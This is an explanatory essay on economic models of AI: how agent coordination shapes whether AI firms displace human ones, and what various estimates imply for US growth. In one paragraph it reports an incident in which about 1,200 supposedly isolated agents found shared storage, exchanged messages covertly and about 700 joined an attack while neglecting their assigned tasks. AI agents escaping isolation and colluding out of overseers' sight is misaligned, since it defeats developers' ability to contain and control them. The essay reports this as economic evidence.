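An industry changes gradually when people and AI are good at different tasks, because a firm then gains from employing both. It changes suddenly when one side coordinates much better than the other, because adding the weaker side makes a large firm less productive, so people and AI end up in separate firms. The same industry can go through both, with jobs declining slowly and then collapsing. Imas and colleagues see the fall in online freelance work as an early example of one kind of firm displacing another, since a freelancer is in effect a firm of one.

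### How well teams of agents work

The explanation for the small economic effects depends on AI agents being poor at coordination, and Imas and colleagues cite several studies to support this. Cemri and co-authors (2025) found that teams of agents failed 41% to 87% of tasks in standard tests because they misunderstood each other, lost information when they passed work on or failed to check it properly. Kim and co-authors (2025) found that adding agents lowered performance by 39% to 70% on planning tasks in which each step depends on the last. Groups of agents without coordination also made early errors up to 17.2 times worse.

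Ord's *Swarm scaling* (September 2026) gives the estimate closest to the model's own measure. A team's output grows with the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so ten times as many agents produce only three to five times as much. In the formula above, this power is the coordination score c for a large firm, so the best AI firm would have between two and five copies.

The estimate leaves out speed, which is one of the main reasons to use many agents. A team that costs twice as much per result may still be worth it if the result arrives in a day instead of a month. The estimate also doesn't show that AI coordinates worse than people, because the 0.75 for human specialists is a number Imas and colleagues chose for their example. A fair comparison would have to measure teams of people on the same tasks.

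The two failure studies date from 2025, and developers have since run much larger teams of agents. OpenAI has run thousands in parallel on open mathematical problems. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said in September 2026 that coordination between agents accounted for less than 10% of recent breakthroughs, and that most of the progress came from single agents working for longer. When OpenAI trains agents together, they tend to end up working independently. Brown has seen the newest systems, and his account supports the paper's premise.

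The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is harder to interpret. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other found a shared storage area and used it to exchange 70,000 messages. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Imas and colleagues count this as a breakdown, because the agents acted on false beliefs about how OpenAI was grading them and neglected their assigned tasks. But they also organised the attack through a channel that nobody had given them, so they may be better at coordinating than the failure rates suggest, even if developers can't yet direct that ability towards useful work.

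Coordination could also improve without better models. In the Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, Harvard researchers describe an artificial market in which agents bid for the chance to act and earn or lose virtual money according to what they contribute. The agents gradually took on specialised roles in mathematics, finance, hardware design and other areas. The researchers conclude that better rules may make a group of agents more capable, as stronger individual models do.

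Specialised agents would weaken another premise, that AI firms consist of identical copies. Suppose a company trained one model with a coder's skills and another with a writer's, each with a coordination of 0.78 and a running cost of 1. Together they would have a competence of 5, like the human team, and would produce 14.7 units per copy. Human specialists' pay would then fall to about 0.94, instead of 2.90 as in the minimal AGI stage, even though neither model would be better than a human specialist at anything.

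### Doubts about the model

Imas and colleagues describe their results as scenarios that follow from assumptions, not forecasts. They use an output formula they call a little "ad hoc" to make the numbers concrete, but their general results rest on broader assumptions.

The human team's lead over AI depends heavily on the use of the harmonic mean. With it, the team's competence of 5 is almost three times the average for people working alone, which is the AI's level in the first stage. With an ordinary average, a coder alone would score 5, the average for all 14 people would be 4.4, and the team's lead would shrink to 13%. Human firms are therefore well protected from average AI only if a product needs several skills and strength in one can't make up for weakness in another. A software company that also needs sales and legal advice fits that description better than a firm that only translates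 text.

The model also compares economies before and after a change in AI as if every firm adjusted at once. It leaves out the years that companies may need to reorganise, and the people in it never retrain. Imas and colleagues acknowledge that regulation, competition between AI providers, limited computing capacity and rigid supply contracts would probably prevent a single firm from taking over.

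The small economic effects could also have other explanations. The paper itself cites tests by the company Mercor in which models scored 67% on self-contained professional tasks but 24% on workflows with many steps. A single agent's failure to finish a long workflow is a problem of skill or reliability, and it would limit AI's economic effects even if agents coordinated perfectly.

Data on new companies only partly match the model. Start-ups built around AI employ 25% fewer people than similar companies of the same age, according to research by Kim and Koning that the paper cites. This fits the idea that firms first use AI to become leaner. But these start-ups' share of managers is also roughly 15% lower, whereas the model predicts that people who coordinate will become more valuable. The finding and the prediction may be compatible if experienced engineers now direct the agents without the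 title of manager.

Organisations could also grow for a reason outside the model. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI can record knowledge that only people on the spot used to have and help a central office act on it. A company could then manage more people and branches from the centre even if its AI agents never coordinated well.

### What the model implies for thresholds

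Imas writes that the project defines its thresholds by how they transform the economy. This is surprising in a paper co-written by Shane Legg, who helped coin the term AGI to describe a kind of machine. The definitions only partly fit Imas's description, because minimal AGI and supercompetent AI are still comparisons with people. Only the coordination threshold of 1 is purely economic. It marks the point beyond which a larger AI firm always produces more per copy, and it would be the same however well or badly people worked together.

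The first stage supports critics of AGI as a milestone. AI can match the average person without putting anyone out of work, and the largest effects come from an ability that most benchmarks don't measure. By contrast, Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, expects AI that can do people's cognitive work to lead to a rapid spread of robots. Part of the disagreement is again about definitions. The minimal AGI in the table has a coding skill of 1.69, compared with 9 for a human coder, so it can't do most of the work that Binder has in mind.

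Minimal AGI is also a very broad stage. In the example, it includes any AI with skill between 1.69 and 9 in both tasks and coordination between 0.78 and 1. An AI at the top of the skill range would match both the best coder and the best writer, and each copy would produce 26 units, almost twice as much as a member of the human team. On both of the paths described earlier, all 12 specialists suddenly lose their jobs while the AI is still in this stage, so an observer who waited for the AI to reach the next stage would miss the loss.

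That loss happens when AI firms become cheaper than human ones, and this doesn't occur at a fixed level of AI ability either. The point depends on what people will accept and what computing costs, so nobody could find it by testing the AI alone. If computing became 5% cheaper, for example, the change would come at a coordination of about 0.83 instead of 0.85.

The coordination threshold is a stronger challenge to the critics because, in the model, the structure of an industry can change abruptly when coordination passes 1, even though AI abilities improve continuously. Narayanan and Kapoor see no level of capability with special significance, and Cowen (2026), in *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, calls strong AI "a continuum rather than a discrete point".

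It is less clear how abrupt the change would be in practice. By the paper's formula, a large AI firm that grew a thousandfold would produce only 7% more per copy if its coordination score were 1.01, and 41% more if it were 1.05. An advantage of 7% might not outweigh a competition authority's objections or customers' wish for a second supplier. The result that one firm takes over completely also assumes an unlimited market, and real markets are finite. Industries could therefore become more concentrated gradually as coordination scores rise, with no visible break at 1.

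Testing one system at a time may also fail to detect AGI. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) suggests that AGI may arrive as societies of agents that can do more together than any one model. Metaculus requires a single system to pass all its tests, and most definitions of AGI compare one system with one person, so both would miss a group of mediocre agents that worked together extremely well.

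Imas and colleagues propose measuring coordination directly by giving the same work to different numbers of identical agents, holding the computing power per agent constant and recording how output grows. Repeating this with each new generation of AI models would show how close they were to the threshold. It would also show whether coordination differs between kinds of work. This seems likely, since agents can search for security flaws separately but have to agree on the design of a building. Imas and colleagues also want statistics on firms to count rented computing power as well as staff. A company with ten employees and 10,000 agents looks tiny in today's employment data, but in the economic model it would be one of the largest firms in the economy.

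## Estimates of national growth and when it might jump

AI could take over an entire industry and hardly affect national growth, because most industries are a small part of the economy. The national effect depends on how much of the economy AI changes, how much it saves there, and how much the remaining work limits the overall gain. Economists use very different figures for all three, so their estimates of what AI might add to annual US growth by 2030 range from less than 0.1 to about 4 percentage points.

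### The basic arithmetic

Most estimates start from Hulten's theorem, which economists use to add up improvements in many parts of an economy. Under the theorem, total factor productivity rises by roughly the share of spending on the affected work multiplied by the proportion of its cost that the improvement saves. If a country spends 3% of its income on bookkeeping and AI makes bookkeeping 20% cheaper, the country frees 0.6% of its resources for other uses, and its productivity rises by about 0.6%.

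This is a one-time rise in the level of output. If firms take ten years to adopt the new software, growth is 0.06 percentage points higher in each of those years and then returns to its old rate. If they take 30 years, the yearly boost is 0.02 points. The multiplication works well for small savings, but when a cost falls by 80%, people change what they buy and how they organise their work, and its result can be much too high or too low.

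### Two estimates from task savings

The economist Daron Acemoglu published the best-known low estimate of AI's effect on growth in 2024. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025), an essay for Epoch AI, gives its inputs in round figures. About 20% of US work, measured by wages, was exposed to language models. Companies could profitably automate only 23% of that work, or 4.6% of all work. Automation would save about 30% of labour costs on that 4.6%, and since labour made up about half of all costs, this was a 15% saving in total costs. Multiplying 4.6% by 15% gives a gain of 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year.

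The 23% came from a study of computer vision, in which AI interprets images. Without that reduction, the same calculation would give 3%.

Anthropic's *Estimating productivity gains*, from November 2025, used Claude to analyse 100,000 anonymised conversations with AI. Claude estimated how long each task would have taken a professional without AI and how long it took with AI. By these estimates, the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and AI saved about 80% of that time. Savings ranged from 20% for checking diagnostic images to 95% for compiling information from reports.

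Anthropic then matched the conversations with a standard list of the tasks in each occupation. It weighted each task by the time workers spend on it and by the occupation's share of national wages, and assumed no gain on tasks that didn't appear in the conversations. If the whole economy adopted AI over ten years and the models never improved, labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8 percentage points a year and total factor productivity by an extra 1.1 points.

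That is about 16 times Acemoglu's figure. Explaining the gap requires putting both estimates in the same units. A worker who saves 80% of the time on a task can do five times as much of it, a gain of 1.61 on the logarithmic scale that Anthropic uses. A total gain of 18% over ten years then implies that AI affected about 11% of all work. Multiplying 1.61 by labour's share of income, roughly 0.6, gives a saving of 0.97, compared with Acemoglu's 0.15.

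| Inputs | Share of work affected | Saving on that work | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's | 4.6% | 0.15 | 0.7% |
| Anthropic's share, Acemoglu's saving | 11% | 0.15 | 1.7% |
| Acemoglu's share, Anthropic's saving | 4.6% | 0.97 | 4.5% |
| Anthropic's | 11% | 0.97 | 11% |

The saving per task accounts for most of the difference. Using Anthropic's figure for that saving in Acemoglu's calculation raises his result more than sixfold, while using its figure for the share of work raises it about two and a half times.

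The 80% is also the weakest number in Anthropic's calculation. The conversations don't show the time people spend checking and correcting Claude's work afterwards, and people tend to bring Claude tasks they expect it to help with. Anthropic lists randomised trials that found time savings of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and one in which people took longer with AI. With the middle result, 26%, Anthropic's method would give an extra 0.3 percentage points a year instead of 1.8.

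The share of work is uncertain too. In January 2026 Anthropic repeated the exercise with a million conversations and had to decide how often a task must appear to be counted. It chose the cut-off that reproduced its earlier result of 1.8 points. Counting every task that appeared at least 15 times would have given about 5 points a year.

The January report also accounted for Claude's failures by multiplying the time saved on each task by the success rate for that task. This lowered the estimate to 1.2 percentage points a year for conversations in Anthropic's own app and 1.0 for use through other companies' software. Even one extra point a year for a decade would return US productivity growth to the rates of the late 1990s and early 2000s.

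The correction treats a failed attempt as if the worker had never tried AI, which leaves out the time spent on that attempt. Suppose a 90-minute task takes 18 minutes with AI, and a third of the attempts fail so badly that the worker has to start again alone. The average time is then 18 minutes plus a third of 90, or 48 minutes. If every task followed this pattern, the original estimate of 1.8 points would fall to about 0.7.

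### Bottlenecks

Hulten's theorem also leaves out how much tasks depend on each other. Suppose a drug company spends half its effort designing molecules and half testing them, and can't sell a drug without doing both. If AI makes design free, the company can move everyone to testing, but its output only doubles. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* gives a formula for such cases, simplified from work by the economist Benjamin Jones:

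output = 1 ÷ (r + (1 − r)/s)

Here r is the share of work that AI leaves unchanged, s is how many times more productive it makes the rest, and output was 1 before AI. The formula is a harmonic mean, like the one in the model of coders and writers. If AI makes design ten times as productive, the company's output rises to 1.82. Further progress in design can add little, because output can't exceed 2. Output would also rise to 1.82 if AI made 90% of the company's work twice as productive.

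Jones concludes that the number of tasks AI covers matters more than how brilliant it is at a few, according to *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. Even with unlimited intelligence, research would still depend on physical experiments, regulators' approval and people's willingness to adopt the results.

Suppose AI saves each scientist in a laboratory seven hours of a 40-hour week. If every stage of research sped up equally, the laboratory could do about 21% more research. But if AI helps only with reading and proposing hypotheses, and experiments take as long as before, untested hypotheses could pile up.

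The time saved can still be useful when the backlog grows, because a laboratory that can test ten ideas a month may learn more by picking the best ten of 30 than by testing the only ten it has.

### How strong the weak links are

Charles Jones, another economist who studies growth, calls such limiting tasks "weak links". In *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), he and Christopher Tonetti estimate what would happen to the whole economy if AI did part of today's work in unlimited amounts. The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At an elasticity of 0.5, the formula is the same as the harmonic mean. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, which makes the unautomated tasks an even tighter limit.

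| Share of the economy that AI does without limit | Output at an elasticity of 0.3 | Output at an elasticity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (roughly all software) | 1.01 times today's | 1.02 times |
| One third (roughly all thinking work) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times |
| Half | 1.35 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times |
| 98% | 5.3 times | 50 times |

Unlimited free software would thus raise GDP by no more than about 2%. Even if all work that someone could do remotely at a computer became free and unlimited, GDP would rise by less than 20% at Jones and Tonetti's elasticity. They assume that such work accounts for half of labour's two-thirds share of GDP.

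The elasticity is one of the main points in dispute. At 0.75, automating all thinking work would multiply output by 3.4. Jones and Tonetti cite a study that estimates the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital as a whole at 0.4 to 0.5, but people may find more substitutes as they get used to cheap intelligence. A drug company with free design, for example, could simulate many molecules and run fewer physical tests, but it couldn't replace a trial that the law requires.

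The 1.8-point estimate in Anthropic's January report falls to between 0.7 and 0.9 points if the elasticity of substitution between the tasks in each occupation is 0.5. Correcting for failed tasks as well lowers it to 0.8 or 0.6. With an elasticity of 1.5, workers could concentrate on whatever AI speeds up most, and the estimate would rise to between 2.2 and 2.6 before correcting for failed tasks.

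Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that weak links may slow AI's benefits but bring its dangers forward. An AI that is superhuman only at software can't transform the economy alone, but someone could use it to break the chain by damaging one link, for example by hacking the financial system or a virology laboratory.

### The case for a jump

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces the disagreement over growth largely to how seriously each side takes weak links. But an economy with weak links could automate a great deal of work with modest results and then grow very fast once few of them remain. In the right-hand column of the table, automating the first half of the economy only doubles output, while going from 90% to 98% automation multiplies it by five.

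How soon growth might jump depends on how quickly the share of tasks left to people shrinks. By Jones and Tonetti's estimates, machines did 33% of tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. The share left to people fell from 67% to 19%, halving about every 40 years. Windows on Theory considers what would happen if that share instead halved every six months, in step with a doubling of METR's time horizon. Machines would then go from doing half the tasks in an occupation to 97% in two years, compared with 160 years at the historical pace.

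The six-month figure describes only what AI could do, and it assumes that tasks become rarer with length according to a particular mathematical pattern. Windows on Theory calls it extremely aggressive. If AI automated 9% of the remaining tasks each year, the same step would take about 29 years.

Erdil objects that Acemoglu's estimate is based on the tasks AI can already do and leaves out those it will learn to do, which he expects to produce most of the future gains. He points to a 2016 table of AI's abilities by the researcher Andrew Ng, which left out programming, mathematics, answering questions and generating images. An estimate of AI's economic effects based on that table would have missed nearly everything people now pay for. Erdil thinks Acemoglu's figure is reasonable for better versions of the language models that existed when Acemoglu made it, but not for the AI of a decade later.

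Jones and Tonetti's history supports Erdil on this point, although they expect slow growth. They calculate that 87% of the growth in total factor productivity in US private business up to 2023 would not have happened if machines had taken on no new tasks after 1950. Better machines for the same tasks contributed little. The 87% is a rough figure because they asked ChatGPT which tasks had been automated, a step they call "heroic".

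People are already using AI for a wider range of tasks. In Anthropic's earlier data, 36% of occupations used Claude for at least a quarter of their tasks. By the January 2026 report, the cumulative figure was 49%.

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that AI can eventually do all valuable work, including physical work with the help of machines, and that the supply of computing power keeps growing. He divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or maintaining infrastructure, must keep increasing for growth to continue. Supplementary work, such as hospitality or crafts, is valuable, but growth can continue without more of it.

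In Restrepo's model, AI eventually does some of every kind of bottleneck work, because a fixed number of people could not keep up with the rest of the economy. From then on, the economy grows at the same rate as its computing power. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computing power grew a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, or about 29% a year. An economy growing at that rate would double in less than three years.

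If AI also does the scientific work, growth is faster still:

output growth = growth in computing power × (1 + 1/β)

The number β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as knowledge advances. If β is 3, automated science adds a third to growth, so 29% growth in computing power would produce output growth of about 39%. Output still would not explode to infinity, because computing power would have to do so too.

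This result is about the long run, and Restrepo gives no date. He takes the growth of computing power as given, although chips and power stations need materials, land and permits. Whether the economy jumps on the way depends on what is scarce. If computing power is scarce, firms automate the tasks that are cheapest to automate first, and the change is gradual. If computing power is plentiful but the methods for automating tasks are missing, each new method can replace the people doing a task all at once.

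Restrepo also disagrees with Jones and Tonetti about how tasks that are never automated affect growth. In Jones and Tonetti's model, if even 5% of tasks are never automated, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at them. Their examples of such tasks include rewiring a renovated building and playing professional sports. For Restrepo, the effect would depend on which tasks these are. A fixed supply of electricians might stop an economy from growing, while it could keep growing without more football matches.

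AI could also speed up growth by improving AI. Korinek distinguishes machines that reproduce themselves from machines that improve themselves. In Korinek's account, land was the main bottleneck on growth before the industrial revolution, and labour has been since, because nobody can manufacture it. If AI and robots can do people's work, factories can produce the equivalent of labour, and labour will no longer be the bottleneck.

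### The case for decades

Economists who expect slow change point to how steady past growth has been. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises Jones's evidence that US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Electricity, the combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet arrived in that time without changing the long-run rate. A desktop computer is now about 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s, but users' productivity has not risen in proportion.

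These inventions may have kept growth steady when it would otherwise have faded, so AI could be just as important as electricity and still leave growth at 2%.

The 150-year window also starts after the biggest change in growth. According to Windows on Theory, almost everyone lived near subsistence until about 200 years ago, when incomes in the West began to rise by around three quarters of a percent a year. So growth has jumped before, when a different bottleneck was removed. The steady record since then shows that technologies which leave most work to people don't change the growth rate, but it is weaker evidence about a technology that might take over most work.

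Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades because organizations adopt new technology slowly. A better model can appear in months, but a hospital that wants to rely on it has to test it, train staff, settle who is liable for errors and change its procedures.

Electricity is their side's main example. Rinehart (2026) testified to the US Senate's banking committee that factories finished switching to electric power only in the 1940s, about 70 years after Thomas Edison began experimenting with electric light. Rinehart relies on the economic historian Paul David, who called the process "long-delayed and far from automatic". Steam-powered factories had one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. Replacing that engine with an electric motor saved little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor and owners could lay out the factory to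 suit the flow of work, which often required a new building.

Companies that give their staff a chatbot and change nothing else may be at the same stage as factories that had only swapped their steam engine for an electric motor. But companies can reorganise office work without waiting for a building to wear out, and new ones can use AI from the first day. These are reasons to expect AI to spread faster than electricity did, though hospitals, builders and government offices may not reorganise any faster than before.

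AI's effect on annual growth depends as much on how quickly it is adopted as on how much it eventually raises output. If AI would eventually raise output by 18%, Jones and Tonetti's figure for automating all thinking work, annual growth would be about 1.7 percentage points higher if the gain took ten years to arrive. It would be 0.8 points higher over 20 years and 0.4 points higher over 40. Adoption is rarely even, however. If half of the 20-year gain arrived in the middle five years, growth would rise by about 1.7 points during those years and then fall back. That rise would be the steep part of an ordinary adoption curve, but people could mistake it for the start of a growth explosion.

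### What each side expects by 2030

Jones and Tonetti quantify the disagreement by running one model with two rates of machine improvement. In the first version, machines improve as they have across US private business since 1950, about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the second version, every machine improves as fast as those in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

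Both versions include a feedback loop in which automation produces ideas that lead to more automation. A single number measures the loop's strength. Growth accelerates without limit if the number is above 1 and settles at a steady rate if it is below 1. The number is 2.06 in the fast version and 0.95 in the slow one, so a small error in the historical data could put even the slow version above 1. This would make little difference for decades because the loop builds up so gradually.

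The fast version already conflicts with the data. It starts around 2020 with growth of 4.2%, but US productivity has grown by only about 2.2% a year since the end of 2019. Jones and Tonetti present this version as an extreme case, and the economy could still move towards it later.

| Estimate | Main assumption | US growth up to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | AI much like that of 2023, profitable for few tasks | Less than 0.1 points extra a year |
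| Jones and Tonetti, slow version | Machines improve at their historical pace | About 2% in total |
| US, UK, German and Australian executives surveyed in 2025–26 | Their own plans and expectations | About 0.5 points extra a year |
| Anthropic, corrected for failed tasks | Late-2025 models, spreading evenly over ten years | 1.0 to 1.2 points extra a year |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast version | All machines improve as fast as computers | Above 6% in total by 2030 |

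Other estimates fall in between. Jones and Tonetti cite Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who questioned some of Acemoglu's inputs and arrived at an extra 0.7 percentage points of growth a year. Windows on Theory gives Goldman Sachs' figure as about 1.5 points.

Narayanan and Kapoor's view implies an estimate near the top of the table, since a process that takes decades can't have much effect by 2030. The other side's timing is less clear. Restrepo gives no date, and Erdil says only that there is at least a 10% chance that human-level AI arrives by 2030. Korinek expects other changes to come before rapid growth: faster progress in sciences other than AI, a fall in the relative value of thinking work, and then robots that can build more robots. Someone who expects a jump in the 2030s could therefore also expect growth of 2% or 3% in 2029. Ordinary growth until then would be strong evidence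 against the fast version of Jones and Tonetti's model, but only weak evidence against a later jump.

Evidence on the remaining bottlenecks could indicate sooner which side is right. One bottleneck would be easing if scientists' backlogs of untested ideas began to shrink because robots ran the experiments. If the backlogs grew while AI kept improving, Jones and Tonetti's slow version would look more likely.

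### Growth of 10% as a benchmark

Satya Nadella's proposal to judge AI by whether the world economy grows at 10% a year avoids the argument over what AGI means. The world economy now grows by about 3% a year and takes more than 20 years to double. At 10% it would double in just over seven years. A single country can grow very fast by copying richer ones, as Japan did after the Second World War, when its output at least doubled every decade. The world has no richer economy to copy, so sustained growth of 10% would almost certainly mean something fundamental had changed.

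However, 10% growth is an extremely demanding test for AI. Even in the fast version of Jones and Tonetti's model, US growth doesn't reach 10% before about 2040, and in the slow version it is still far below that in 2075. At their elasticity, automating all thinking work within ten years would add less than two percentage points to annual growth. AI could therefore do every office job without growth reaching Nadella's threshold. Nadella also had a commercial reason to prefer a high bar, because Microsoft stood to lose rights and revenue if OpenAI reached AGI.

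Windows on Theory reports that even an extra 1.2 percentage points of growth a year would put US public finances on a sustainable path without higher taxes or lower spending. Some large benefits might hardly appear in GDP. Jones suggests that AI-based research could give people alive today several more decades of healthy life, which they might value more than any rise in income.

GDP is also a poor instrument for detecting a smaller change, because growth varies so much from year to year. Suppose US growth averages 2% with a standard deviation of two points, so that it falls between 0% and 4% in about two years out of three. Averaging over several years removes some of this noise. After n years the remaining uncertainty, the standard error, is 2 ÷ √n points, if good and bad years come at random. By a common rule, a change stands out when it is at least twice the standard error, which gives:

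years needed = (2 × standard deviation ÷ rise in growth)²

For a rise of one point, the answer is (2 × 2 ÷ 1)², or 16 years. The table also shows a steadier measure, with a standard deviation of one point.

| Rise in annual growth | Years needed if growth varies by two points | Years needed if it varies by one point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 1,600 | 400 |
| 0.5 points | 64 | 16 |
| 1 point | 16 | 4 |
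| 1.8 points | 5 | Just over 1 |
| 7 points (from 3% to 10%) | Less than 1 | Less than 1 |

These times are optimistic. After 16 years, a real rise of one point would have only about an even chance of passing the test, because bad luck could pull the average down. Reaching an 80% chance would take about 32 years. The wait would be longer still because recessions last more than a year and agencies revise their figures.

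An effect as small as Acemoglu estimates would never be visible in GDP, while 10% growth would stand out within a year. Most estimates in between would take five years to several decades to confirm. If AI had permanently raised US growth from 2% to 3% at the start of 2026, the increase might not be clear from GDP figures until 2042. By then the economy would be about 17% larger than it would have been at 2% growth.
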